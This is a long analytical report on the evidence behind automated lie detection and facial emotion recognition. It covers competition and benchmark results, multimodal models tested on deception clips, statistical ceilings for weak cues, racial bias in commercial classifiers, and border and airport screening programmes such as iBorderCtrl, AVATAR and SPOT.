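For the runner-up, E is 42.38%, which makes T 1.8%. The rest of its correct answers, 55.8% of all clips, were for clips with the other label. A program that gave every clip that label would also get those clips right, so the runner-up beat a constant answer by at most 1.8 points.

It is unclear which label the runner-up favoured. Zhu and colleagues define a positive as a correctly detected lie, so the program would have missed almost every lie. But their data files code truthful clips as 1, which standard software treats as the positive label. If truthful clips were the positives, the program would have accused almost everyone.

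Zhu and colleagues don't identify the final test set, and neither does the competition's website, *The 2nd Workshop & Challenge on Subtle Visual Computing (SVC)*. The first round used 382 clips from DOLOS. No whole number of correct answers out of 382 gives the winner's 71.35%, so the final round probably used a different set. All three teams' accuracies and F1 scores are consistent with a set of 1,246 clips, which would mean 889 correct answers for the winner and 718 for the runner-up.

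The winning program translated measured facial movements and emotion scores into phrases such as "clearly active". A language model used these phrases to write an analysis and rate mental effort, emotional conflict and suppression. If the final test had 1,246 independent clips, the winner's interval would be 69% to 74%, so chance alone can't explain a lead of almost 14 points.

This 71% is the best recent result for a program tested in a competition, and the organisers say they reproduce and verify submissions. But the result is hard to interpret because the description of the test is missing. It would be a clear advance on the benchmark's 61% if the clips came from a dataset unlike any used in training. If they came from a show the program was trained on, it might have learned about that show or its regular players.

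### From game-show lies to courtroom lies

Low-stakes lies would be an easy source of training data if they resembled lies told in court. Camara and colleagues examined this with 93 rounds of Box of Lies and 110 courtroom clips. They trained a network on each collection and tested it on the other, then trained a network on both.

The network trained on game-show lies was more accurate on the courtroom clips than on the game-show clips. But adding game-show clips to the courtroom training data lowered accuracy on the courtroom clips. If low-stakes lies were just a weaker version of serious ones, the extra examples would probably have helped.

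The speakers' sex may explain the fall. In the versions of the datasets that Camara and colleagues used, 35% of the women's courtroom clips were truthful, compared with 79% of the men's. In Box of Lies, the figures were 53% for women and 40% for men. Sex would therefore have predicted truthfulness in opposite directions in the two datasets, and a network trained on both could have scored lower because it lost the shortcut that worked on the courtroom clips.

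If the game-show network had learned to call women truthful and men deceptive, the same reversal would have made it right for only 33 of the 110 courtroom clips, so its performance there must have come from something else. However, one person appears in 34 of the 93 game-show rounds and another in 21 of the courtroom clips, so a few individuals could have determined the result.

Transfer in the other direction looks poor. When Guo and colleagues trained programs on courtroom clips alone and tested them on MU3D, those with one type of input scored 50 to 57%.

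### Do general-purpose AI models do better?

General-purpose models that process text, images and sometimes sound are trained on far more data than any deception dataset contains. That training could help if the main difficulty were recognising expressions or understanding social situations.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, on video from three datasets without training it on labelled lies. It was 66% accurate on DOLOS, 57% on Bag-of-Lies and 54% on MU3D. The MU3D score is compatible with guessing. The DOLOS score is higher than the 65% scored by one older program trained for the task, but the DOLOS videos come from a show that is on YouTube and whose players are public figures. GPT-4o's training data may have included material about the players, or even some of their stories.

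Qwen-Omni, which also received sound, scored between 45% and 52%. Training other general models on labelled clips didn't reliably help either. VideoLLaMA2, for example, scored between 48% and 53% after such training. *ThinkDeception* (2026) also reports that most of the general models tested stayed near 50%.

Such models can give a plausible reason for any verdict. In one example from *ThinkDeception*, a specially trained model treats brow movements as a sign of stress and cites this as evidence that the speaker is lying. An honest speaker may also be under stress, so the explanation has to be tested, just like the verdict.

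In these experiments, general ability with images and language was not enough for several earlier models. The results don't establish what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. A newer model would also need to be tested on unpublished recordings, because its training data may include the outcome of a famous trial or television episode.

### How strong are the cues?

Psychologists measure the strength of a cue with the standardised difference, d. This is the gap between the average for liars and the average for truth-tellers, divided by the standard deviation within each group. If liars blink 21 times a minute on average, truth-tellers blink 20 times, and the standard deviation is 5, then d is 0.2.

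*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues relate to lying. Liars were somewhat tenser and less forthcoming, and their stories were less convincing. But many behaviours had little or no connection with lying, and the typical effect size (d) was only about 0.1. For eye contact, which many people take as a sign of honesty, it was almost zero.

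Even these values may be too high. Luke's simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) showed how small studies and selective publication could produce much of the published evidence on cues. For example, in a study of 20 liars and 20 truth-tellers, a difference must reach about d = 0.64 to be statistically significant. If the true d is 0.2 and journals print only significant results, every published estimate in the right direction will be at least three times the true value.

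The average human accuracy of 54% comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), in which Bond and DePaulo combined results from 24,483 judges. The judges recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, partly because they tended to believe what they heard.

A program could exceed this average. People may watch the wrong cues or combine the right ones badly, while a program can measure many movements at once without tiring. The amount of information in the recordings limits how accurate it can be.

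### The ceiling for weak cues

A simple model gives the highest accuracy possible with a cue of a given strength. Suppose half the people are lying and the cue is normally distributed in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for truth-tellers and d for liars.

The best rule puts the threshold halfway between the means, at d/2, and calls everyone above it a liar. A truth-teller is judged correctly if her value is below d/2, which has probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. By symmetry, the probability is the same for a liar. Therefore:

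highest accuracy with one cue = Φ(d/2)

For d = 0.2, the accuracy is Φ(0.1), or 54%. Human judges also average 54%, but that doesn't mean they use a single cue of this size.

Now suppose there are k cues of equal strength that vary independently within each group. If a program adds them up, the gap between the groups becomes kd, while the standard deviation grows only to √k. The standardised difference of the sum is therefore d√k, and:

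highest accuracy with k cues = Φ(d√k/2)

Ten independent cues with d = 0.2 give Φ(0.316), or 62%.

| Strength of each cue (d) | One cue | Ten independent cues | Independent cues needed for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 56% | 182 |
| 0.2 | 54% | 62% | 46 |
| 0.4 | 58% | 74% | 12 |

Facial measurements are rarely independent. A smile raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth, so measurements of the two partly overlap. If every pair of cues has a correlation of 0.3, ten cues with d = 0.2 allow an accuracy of only 57%, and adding any number of similar cues won't raise it above that.

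The model can also show what more training data would do. A program doesn't know the true differences between liars and truth-tellers, so it has to estimate them. With n training participants, half of them liars, each estimated difference has an error variance of 4/n. If the program uses m independent measurements and weights each by its estimated difference, its accuracy on new people from the same population is roughly:

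accuracy ≈ Φ(D² / (2√(D² + 4m/n)))

Here D² is the sum of the squared values of d. For ten cues, each with d = 0.2, D² is 0.4. Useless measurements add nothing to D², but they increase m and therefore the error.

| Training participants | Ten useful measurements | Ten useful and 90 useless measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 56% | 52% |
| 200 | 60% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 62% |

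In this example, a larger dataset helps a lot when a program starts with 100 measurements and no information about which ones matter. But once accuracy approaches 62%, adding more people from the same population improves it very little.

### Can combinations reveal what single cues don't?

The developers of the border system were right that cues that are weak individually can be informative in combination. Suppose liars either raise their brows and look away or do neither, while truth-tellers always do exactly one of the two. If each movement is as common among liars as among truth-tellers, neither would help identify liars on its own, but the two together would identify every liar.

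Less extreme combinations can help too. A person's usual blink rate doesn't show whether he is lying now, but subtracting it from his current rate removes some of the variation between people. In the normal model, combining a cue of d = 0.2 with a measurement that is useless on its own but has a 0.9 correlation with the cue raises the accuracy ceiling from 54% to 59%. The 62% ceiling therefore applies to ten independent cues of a given size, and other sets of measurements may have a higher ceiling.

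Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, combined studies that used several cues at once and found that lies could be detected with nearly 70% accuracy. In the normal model, this would require about 28 independent cues, each with d = 0.2. But many of the cues concerned what people said or how they came across, so the accuracy figure doesn't apply to a program that uses only the face.

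Combining measurements also makes it easier to find accidental patterns. Forty facial measurements form 780 pairs, and far more combinations of three or four. A complex rule therefore usually needs more training data than a simple one, which is a good argument for larger datasets.

If strong combinations existed and held for liars in general, programs that search for them should do well across datasets. The programs in the benchmark could learn combinations of dozens of measurements, yet their best average was 61%. DecepGPT could use more complex patterns and averaged 60%. The 71% in the 2026 competition may be an exception. The other results don't rule out a better combination, but given those results, developers who claim to have one need to show that it works on new people in a new setting.

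### Do real stakes make lies easier to detect?

A second reply is that laboratory liars have little to fear, so their cues are weaker than those of a smuggler or murderer. Some evidence supports this. DePaulo and colleagues found stronger cues when people were motivated to succeed, especially if their self-image was involved, and when they lied about something they had done wrong.

If higher stakes doubled the strength of each cue from 0.2 to 0.4, the accuracy ceiling with ten independent cues would rise from 62% to 74%. A dataset of game-show lies could fail to reflect this large improvement, however many players it contained.

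But high stakes also affect honest people. If being on trial raises tension by one standard deviation in liars and by 0.8 in truth-tellers, the difference between the groups (d) is still only 0.2, although both look much more nervous than they would in a laboratory. A program trained on relaxed volunteers might flag almost everyone as lying.

Hartwig and Bond found little difference in how detectable lies were across settings, including between more and less motivated liars. This makes a large benefit from high stakes less likely, but it doesn't fully contradict DePaulo and colleagues, because individual cues can become stronger without making the best combination of them much more accurate.

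A direct test of lie detection would need many people with something serious to lose, independent proof of who was lying, and honest people facing the same questions and consequences. The courtroom dataset has high stakes but no comparable truthful group, so adding more clips chosen the same way would mainly give a more precise measure of how well a classifier tells defendants from witnesses.

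## How reliable are commercial emotion classifiers outside their training data?

Training data is less scarce for emotion classifiers than for deception classifiers, because developers can collect photographs from the internet and pay people to label the faces. A training set may hold hundreds of thousands of images. Commercial products still make many mistakes on new recordings. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) tested eight products on 937 short videos. The products gave the expected emotion label for 48% to 62% of the videos, while people did so for 72%.

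An accuracy of 75% measured on 30,000 independent photographs has a margin of error of about half a percentage point. This random error matters less than which faces the collection contains and what the labels mean.

### Which faces are in the training sets?

AffectNet has about a million images, and annotators labelled 291,651 of them by hand as neutral, happy, sad, surprised, fearful, angry, disgusted or contemptuous. RAF-DB has 29,672 images and uses the same categories without contempt. The pictures in both datasets came from internet searches. A search for "angry man" mostly finds pictures that somebody thought looked angry, so angry people with calm faces will rarely appear in such a dataset.

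Many of the pictures also show people posing. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined about 380 images from each collection. They counted a smile as posed if the lip corners rose and the lips parted but the cheeks stayed down. For other expressions, they looked for a recognisable actor, a plain single-colour background, or someone facing the camera under bright artificial light. By these rules, 46.5% of the AffectNet sample (95% interval 41% to 52%) and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample (30% to 40%) were posed.

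These rules are rough, since a person in front of a plain wall may really be sad. Khan and Stinson also sampled equal numbers of images for each label, but both collections contain far more happy faces than any other kind. The percentages therefore don't apply directly to the full collections, though they show that photographs described as "in the wild" include many performances.

A program trained on exaggerated expressions may fail on milder ones. In an earlier experiment that Dupré and colleagues describe, a program called CERT recognised 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones. People's accuracy fell much less, from 88% to 79%.

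Textbook expressions also seem to be uncommon at home. KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research* describes a November 2026 study of hour-long recordings made every month in the homes of infants aged 6 to 17 months. The researchers looked for exact matches to the expressions psychologists use in experiments. The happy face was the most common, but it appeared during only 12% of the time a baby could see a full face. The study didn't measure what the adults felt, so it can't show how often happy people smile. It does suggest that a dataset full of broad smiles and deep scowls doesn't resemble ordinary life.

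A large collection can also leave out whole groups of people. One early dataset, JAFFE, showed ten Japanese women performing six expressions. The two video collections that Dupré and colleagues used include men and women, but most are white. One collection shows people aged 18 to 45 and the other shows students aged 18 to 25, so the results can't show how well the eight products work on children or pensioners.

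### What do the labels record?

*Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* lists several ways researchers label recordings of faces. Trained raters or lay people may choose from a list of six to 24 emotions, or a small group of annotators may check whether they agree. Coders may record only the muscle movements. Some researchers ask the people in the recordings what they felt. Only this last method uses the person's own account, although people can misremember or misreport their emotions.

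AffectNet's labels record only how a face looked to an annotator, because the photographs came from the internet and nobody can ask the people in them what they felt.

Annotators also disagree, which limits the score a program can reach. If seven out of ten annotators would call a photograph angry and three would call it disgusted, and the dataset keeps one annotator's answer, even the best possible program will match it only 70% of the time on photographs like this. Of the two research models that Khan and Stinson tested, the one trained on RAF-DB has a published accuracy of 89%, and the one trained on AffectNet has 66%. Disagreement between annotators may account for some of the gap, but AffectNet's images may also be harder to classify.

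Dupré and colleagues measured disagreement among the 14 people who judged their videos. They used kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.58 for the 14 people and 0.47 for the eight products. If both groups used each of the six emotion labels about as often as the creators of the video collections did, any two people or any two products would agree by chance on about 20% of the videos. Under that assumption, pairs of people agreed on about 66% of the videos and pairs of products on about 58%. A customer who switched products could therefore expect a different emotion label for roughly four videos in ten.

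The annotators' culture may matter too. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces. Researchers also disagree on how many emotion labels there should be, with proposed lists ranging from six to more than twenty categories (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*).

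### How did the eight products perform?

Dupré and colleagues used 937 videos. In 467 of them, 78 people acted out six emotions at a psychologist's request. The other 470 showed students watching film and television scenes chosen to provoke emotions. The students' expressions were spontaneous, but the researchers who made that collection picked out the emotional moments and labelled them by their own judgement.

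| | Correct labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 72% to 73% |
| Facet (Emotient) | 62% | 59% to 65% |
| FaceReader (VicarVision) | 57% | 54% to 60% |
| EmotionRecognition (Neurodata Lab) | 57% | 54% to 60% |
| FaceAnalysis (Visage Technologies) | 55% | 52% to 58% |
| Cognitive Services: Face (Microsoft) | 53% | 49% to 56% |
| Affdex (Affectiva) | 50% | 47% to 54% |
| EmotionalTracking (MorphCast) | 49% | 45% to 52% |
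| FaceVideo (CrowdEmotion) | 48% | 45% to 52% |

All eight products did better than calling every video happy, which would have been right 29% of the time. But their scores were lower than those in some earlier tests on still photographs of posed expressions, where Facet reached 97%, FaceReader 89% and Affdex 73%.

The two best products came close to human accuracy on the posed videos. Most products did worse on the spontaneous ones, where happiness accounted for 42% of the labels. Only three of the 470 spontaneous videos were labelled "anger". A product that recognised all three would have a 95% Wilson interval of 44% to 100% for its detection rate, so this test provides almost no evidence about whether the software can recognise spontaneous anger.

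The intervals in the table are also somewhat too narrow, because each person in the posed collection appears in about six videos. If the results for the same person's videos had a correlation of 0.2, the 467 posed videos would be equivalent to only about 234 independent videos. Adjusting for this wouldn't remove the gap between people and the best product, but it would make the ranking of products with similar scores even less certain.

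People's lead over the software is harder to interpret, because the "correct" answer for the spontaneous videos was the impression of the people who built the collection, and other people will tend to share it. The test therefore doesn't prove that people are better than software at knowing what somebody feels.

### Differences by race

Researchers can sometimes test a product for racial bias without knowing what people felt. *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) compared the scores that two products gave to black and white basketball players with similar smiles. The 400 pictures were official portraits from the 2016–17 NBA season, so the players were all men of similar age, wore similar clothes and faced the camera.

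*Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue's summary for a general audience in The Conversation, compares Face++'s scores for Darren Collison, who is black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white. Face++ gave their smiles nearly equal scores, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but rated Collison as 27% angry and Hayward as 0.13% angry.

On average, Face++ rated black players as twice as angry as white players, and a difference remained after Rhue matched players by how much they smiled. Microsoft's Face service rated black players as three times as contemptuous, mainly when their expressions were ambiguous, and the difference disappeared as their smiles widened. A ratio of three can describe a small absolute difference if both scores are low, but a company searching for threatening faces in a crowd could still stop more black men. Comparing players by smile depends on the smile scores being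 equally accurate for both groups.

Khan and Stinson looked for similar differences in two research models, using photographs that annotators had sorted into seven categories of perceived race. Among the faces that the models labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, 23% of those seen as white were smiling, compared with 33% of those seen as black and 38% of those seen as Southeast Asian.

These percentages depend partly on how many people in each group smile, so they don't directly measure how often a smiling person gets a negative label. Suppose a model gives negative labels to 5% of smiling faces and 50% of unsmiling faces in every group. If 60% of one group smile in their photographs, 13% of that group's negative labels will go to smiling people. If 80% of another group smile, the share rises to 29%, even though the model's labeling rates are the same for both groups. A more direct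 measure would be the percentage of smiling people in each group who get a negative label.

### Do newer models do better?

The 2018 and 2020 tests are no guide to the accuracy of products on sale in late 2026. Dupré and colleagues warned that newer versions might give different results, and their highest-scoring product, Facet, was already off the market because Apple had bought its developer. Despite progress in research models, accuracy remains a problem. OpenFace 3.0, the free toolkit from 2025, matches only 60% of the AffectNet labels.

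Multimodal language models can also name an emotion in a photograph. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a benchmark for them. These models could have an advantage over older classifiers when the photograph isn't tightly cropped, because they can use objects in the scene, such as a birthday cake or a coffin, as well as the face.

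Photographs from the internet are also a weak test for these models, which may have been trained on some of the same photographs and their captions. A model that has learned how people describe pictures could match annotators' labels very closely without being any better at identifying what the person in the picture felt.

### How often do angry people scowl?

Most commercial emotion classifiers follow basic emotion theory, which Ekman popularized. The theory holds that a few emotions, usually happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust, each have a characteristic facial expression in every culture. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) argues that facial movements are not reliable or specific enough to infer emotions from. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific one if people who aren't angry rarely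 do. These requirements correspond to a classifier's sensitivity and specificity.

Barrett said in Northeastern Global News' *‘Emotion detection’ AI is a $20 billion industry* that people meet the first requirement, making the expected expression, "about 20 to 30 percent of the time". Barrett and colleagues revisited the question in a 2026 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. According to a Ukrainian news report on that paper, InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), people in Western studies scowled in 35% of cases of anger and did something else, such as banging a fist on the table, in the rest.

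A high score on labelled photographs may prove little about how well a program detects emotion. Suppose a program recognises 89% of scowls. If only 35 of every 100 angry people scowl, it will find about 31 of them by their scowls. It can still score very well on a photograph collection, because the collection contains few angry people who don't look angry. The score shows that the program's labels match the annotators' labels for pictures of that kind. A claim about what people feel needs separate evidence, such as a comparison with what they report at the time.

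Some uses don't need that evidence. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) reports that in 2020 a Canon subsidiary fitted its Beijing office with doors that opened when someone grinned. These doors only have to recognise a grin, regardless of how the employee feels.

People make the same inference without software. InternetUA describes the case of Melissa Lucio, whom a Texas court sentenced to death in 2008 after a Texas Ranger testified that her bowed head and averted eyes meant guilt. An opinion by Barrett and colleagues that nobody can determine feelings or guilt from a face helped stop her execution in 2022. In 2026 an appeals court refused to overturn her conviction.

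Even actors don't consistently produce the textbook expressions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analyzes photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. Other people judged the photographs differently when they could also read the scenario.

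### A scowl as a probabilistic signal

Defenders of basic emotion theory can accept the 35% figure and still argue that a scowl is evidence of anger. Suppose a person is angry at 100 of 2,000 separate moments. If they scowl in 35% of the angry moments and 5% of the other 1,900, perhaps while concentrating or squinting, there will be 35 scowls with anger and 95 without. A scowl then raises the probability of anger from 5% to 35/130, or 27%, but a program that reported "angry" at every scowl would still be wrong almost three times out of four.

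The share of scowls that signal anger depends heavily on how often people scowl when they are not angry. If they did so 1% of the time instead of 5%, there would be only 19 such scowls, and 35 of the 54 total scowls, or 65%, would be signs of anger. In either case, the absence of a scowl is weak evidence that someone is not angry, since people usually don't scowl when they are angry.

Context can help a great deal. Suppose an observer knows that a person has just been insulted, and that people are angry in 20% of such moments. If people still scowl 5% of the time when they aren't angry, a scowling person now has a 64% chance of being angry. The improvement comes from knowing about the insult, which a camera pointed at the face can't detect.

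Khan and Stinson also describe the psychologist Fridlund's view that a facial expression is mainly a message to other people. On this view, an employee who smiles at a rude customer may be signalling cooperation. A program that read the smile as happiness would then be wrong, even if it measured the smile perfectly.

Other researchers think that six categories are too few and that richer data will reveal more. *Semantic Space Theory* (Cowen and Keltner, 2021) proposes measuring how many distinct patterns of emotional behaviour exist and whether they have sharp boundaries. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* applies this approach to 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that differ between emotional experiences.

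This is evidence that faces are related to feelings. But a relationship across thousands of videos can be much too weak to identify one person's emotion, as with cues to lying. If the videos were independent and fell into two equal groups, a standardised difference of 0.02 would be statistically detectable. A classifier using a cue that weak would be right 50.4% of the time.

### Can machine learning settle the dispute?

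Barrett is a founder of the theory of constructed emotion, the main rival to basic emotion theory. According to this theory, the brain uses context and past experience to construct each emotion and its expression to fit the moment. In the 2026 paper, Barrett and colleagues examined machine-learning studies by supporters of both theories. InternetUA reports that they concluded the models only reproduced the assumptions and examples that the researchers had put into them.

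In 2005, an early emotion recognition program rated the *Mona Lisa* as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. These scores add up to 100%, with nothing assigned to amusement, boredom or no emotion at all. A modern classifier that must choose from a fixed list also cannot report anything outside that list. If annotators have sorted the training photographs into six groups by appearance, a program will find six patterns of appearance whether or not people have six basic emotions.

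Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, found a related problem in brain research when they reanalysed a study that had linked patterns of brain activity to 34 emotion categories. Using a method that made fewer assumptions about the patterns, they couldn't find the original links and saw large differences between people. However, they started from a theory that predicts such variation, and a method with fewer assumptions may also miss weak regularities. The reanalysis is therefore stronger evidence that results depend on the method than that the categories don't exist.

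The criticism also applies to constructionist research, because a model designed to find variety is likely to find it. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing the same varied data under different theories and adding voice, words and context. This would improve on another large collection of cropped faces if the researchers also had a record of what the participants felt. *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning* describes a competition in which 12 teams used physiological measurements to try to predict people's own reports of their feelings. The same scoring would work for camera-based classifiers.

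*Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2023) tried to reconcile the two theories by suggesting that basic emotion theory explains bodily states while constructed emotion theory explains feelings. *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* (Barrett, Atzil and colleagues, 2025) replied that this misrepresents constructed emotion theory. Even if the compromise were right, an emotion classifier would need more evidence, because a bodily state that exists in every culture may not show on the face.

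### Companies that dropped emotion features

Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would withdraw the emotion-inference feature of its Face service, which appeared in both Rhue's study and the comparison of eight products. The company cited privacy concerns, the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, and doubts about whether the inferences carry over to other uses, regions and groups of people.

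*Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion* describes a system that the hiring company HireVue launched in 2014. The system extracted micro-expressions, tone of voice and other measurements from video interviews, and compared applicants with a client's best employees. HireVue, whose clients include Goldman Sachs, Intel and Unilever, dropped facial analysis in 2021 after criticism from scholars and civil-rights groups, but kept tone of voice as a criterion.

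## What evidence have agencies and companies offered, and what does the law require?

The EU, the US Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon have all paid for work on detecting liars at borders, in airports or among their own staff. None of these projects has produced a sound public measurement of accuracy on the people it was meant to judge, and the law mostly hasn't required one. EU law bans some emotion classifiers and will require developers of others to declare how accurate their classifiers are, but it sets no minimum. US law restricts lie detectors in private workplaces regardless of their accuracy, and it forbids companies to advertise accuracy claims they can't support.

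### The iBorderCtrl pilot

After the 32-person experiment, the iBorderCtrl project tried its system on volunteers at EU borders. When a traveller who had done the online interview reached the border, a guard's tablet showed a score out of 100 and a risk category. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* describes a reporter's experience of using the system before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system classified four answers as false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian policeman told her that she needed further checks because of the result, but nobody carried them out. She obtained the result only by filing a request under European privacy law.

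One wrong result can't establish an error rate, but this one is close to what one would expect from the laboratory experiment. In that experiment, the network classified truthful participants correctly 75.55% of the time on average. If that figure refers to single answers, as seems likely, an honest traveller who answers 16 questions would have an average of 3.9 answers classified as lies (16 × 0.2445).

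The pilot could have measured the false-alarm rate directly by asking a few hundred volunteers to answer truthfully and recording the share of them it flagged. Patrick Breyer, then a German member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission what share of travellers the system had classified as liars, how often it was wrong, and whether it was wrong more often about some groups. According to his *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*, the Commissioner for Home Affairs replied in 2020 that the project had not evaluated any of these.

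The Commission had sounded more confident in 2019, when it stated that a technical review had confirmed "the statistical significance of the automatic deception detection system". It refused to release the review, and O'Shea and colleagues published no significance test, so outsiders could not check the statement. Even if the statement was correct, statistical significance would only mean that the system probably did better than guessing.

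### Breyer's lawsuit

Breyer asked for the project's documents in November 2018. The EU's Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, released some and withheld or redacted others, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved. The Intercept reports that researchers at the Hermes Center, a digital-rights group in Milan, also requested documents and received hundreds of pages, many completely blacked out.

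Breyer sued in March 2019, and the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour in December 2021. It found that the agency had failed to deal with his request for the documents on the project's authorisation and had withheld too much of several other documents. According to Breyer, the agency had to release general discussions of the ethics and legality of automated lie detection but could withhold those about iBorderCtrl's own technology. The court considered that the participants' duty to publish scientific findings would satisfy the public's interest in the results. The agency told the court that a project can qualify for EU funding even if its methods are not recognised by science.

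He appealed, arguing that the public's interest in checking the technology outweighed commercial secrecy. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023, though it found fault with some of the lower court's reasoning. According to DeBandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, one fault was that the General Court had relied on the participants' obligation to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice said that an obligation to respect rights doesn't prove that anyone has respected them, so it can't justify refusing the documents needed to check. This didn't change the outcome, because the General Court's decision also rested on other grounds.

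Patrick Breyer draws a more favourable lesson in *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*. He says that the results of an EU project are not automatically trade secrets and that the public can ask for documents while research is still going on. He also says the released documents prove that everyone involved knew the lie detector would be illegal and unethical to use. This is his interpretation as the plaintiff, and the material he quotes from the project's communications plan is narrower. The plan acknowledged that using the technology at borders would need new legislation, and proposed approaching lawmakers to encourage it. The Commission had publicly described iBorderCtrl as research that did not envisage deploying a working system.

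The two courts ruled on access to documents. Neither had to decide whether the lie detector worked.

### The AVATAR kiosk

AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time) is a kiosk developed at the University of Arizona with money from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). An animated officer asks questions while sensors record the traveller's eyes, voice, posture and face, whereas iBorderCtrl depends on the face alone.

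The published accuracy figures have fallen over time. In an early interview with The Daily Wildcat, the university's student newspaper, the developer Douglas Derrick said the system was right 84% of the time, and 93% when it also used changes in the voice. CT Strategies' *'AVATAR' Technology Utilizes Artificial Intelligence to Interview Border Crossers* reported a later estimate of 60% to 75%, compared with 54% to 60% for people. The early tests may have been easier, or their results may have been partly luck.

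The developers tested the kiosk outside the laboratory, but field tests of this kind can't easily measure accuracy. Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues report on two tests with people applying to trusted-traveller programmes, which give low-risk travellers faster border checks. A pilot at Nogales, on the Mexican border, produced more than 250 interviews and exposed some engineering problems. According to CT Strategies, the kiosk had trouble with background noise and with people who began to answer before it had finished the question. But nearly all volunteers for such a programme are probably honest, and nobody has an independent record of who lied, so the interviews can't be used to estimate what share of smugglers the kiosk would catch.

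Researchers have to stage lies in order to know who is lying. Elkins, Derrick and Gariup (2012) staged them in an experiment with EU border guards, reported in *The Voice and Eye Gaze Behavior of an Imposter*; Gariup worked for Frontex, the EU border agency. San Diego State University's *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018) describes a mock customs check with 82 volunteers, half of them carrying fake drugs. In a test of that size, an accuracy of 75% has a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 83%. At 60%, the lower end of the claimed range, the interval is about 49% to 70%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

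Frontex also sponsored a field test at Bucharest airport, announced in the University of Arizona's *BORDERS' Avatar on Duty in Bucharest Airport* (2013), and Canada's border agency tried the kiosk in 2016. Privacy International's *US finds border AI kiosk system too slow for operational use*, which summarises a 2018 news report, says the department objected to the kiosk's speed. That objection doesn't address its accuracy. According to Best Practice AI, the developers had suggested other uses, including processing applications for asylum and citizenship, although an asylum seeker describing torture is in a very different situation from a volunteer carrying a bag of fake drugs.

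### SPOT and its 94,854 passengers

Unlike most studies of deception classifiers, the US airport programme SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques) had a great deal of data, but the data couldn't be used to determine whether its screening worked.

SPOT relied on officers rather than software. From 2007, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) trained them to look for 94 signs of stress, fear or deception among passengers in the security queue, each worth a number of points. Passengers with enough points were searched and casually questioned, and those who then reached a higher threshold were referred to the police. By 2012, the programme had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and had cost about $900 million.

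A 2011 validation study commissioned by DHS compared 23,265 passengers whom officers had picked by the SPOT rules with 71,589 supposedly picked at random. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely to find a high-risk passenger, depending on the definition of high-risk. The definitions included having forged documents or illegal items and being arrested by the police.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, obtained the data and found the results inconclusive. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) identifies several faults, including one that affects the arrest figures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a passenger needs four points to be searched and six to be referred to the police. Someone picked under SPOT starts the search with at least four points and needs at most two more, while someone picked at random may start with none and need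 all six. Even if the two behave identically during the search, the first is much more likely to be referred to the police, and only passengers who are referred can be arrested. Most of the arrests in the SPOT group were for reasons such as outstanding warrants, drunkenness or suspected illegal entry, whereas everyone arrested in the random group had forged documents or prohibited items.

The officers also knew how each passenger had been chosen, so they may have searched the random group less carefully. At one airport, the selection wasn't truly random, because officers called out whatever number came into their heads and picked that passenger. Also, 61% of the random group passed through between July and September 2010, compared with 33% of the SPOT group, and the mix of travellers may have been different in those months.

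A second part of the study used records of 247,630 passengers referred between 2006 and 2010 and found that 14 of 41 behavioural signs were associated with a high-risk outcome. GAO considered the records too unreliable for this analysis, partly because the database had room for only eight behaviours per passenger. The records also cover only passengers whom officers had already found suspicious, so they can't show how often other passengers behave the same way.

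Outside experts had little chance to find these problems. DHS convened a panel of 12 researchers and law enforcement professionals, who met for one day. For security reasons, they weren't allowed to see the list of signs, the data or the complete report.

DHS rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding and argued that GAO had introduced errors by using different statistical methods. GAO replied that it had first repeated the contractor's own analysis and got essentially the same result. The more basic issue was whether the groups were treated the same way, because the right statistical method can't make them comparable if they weren't.

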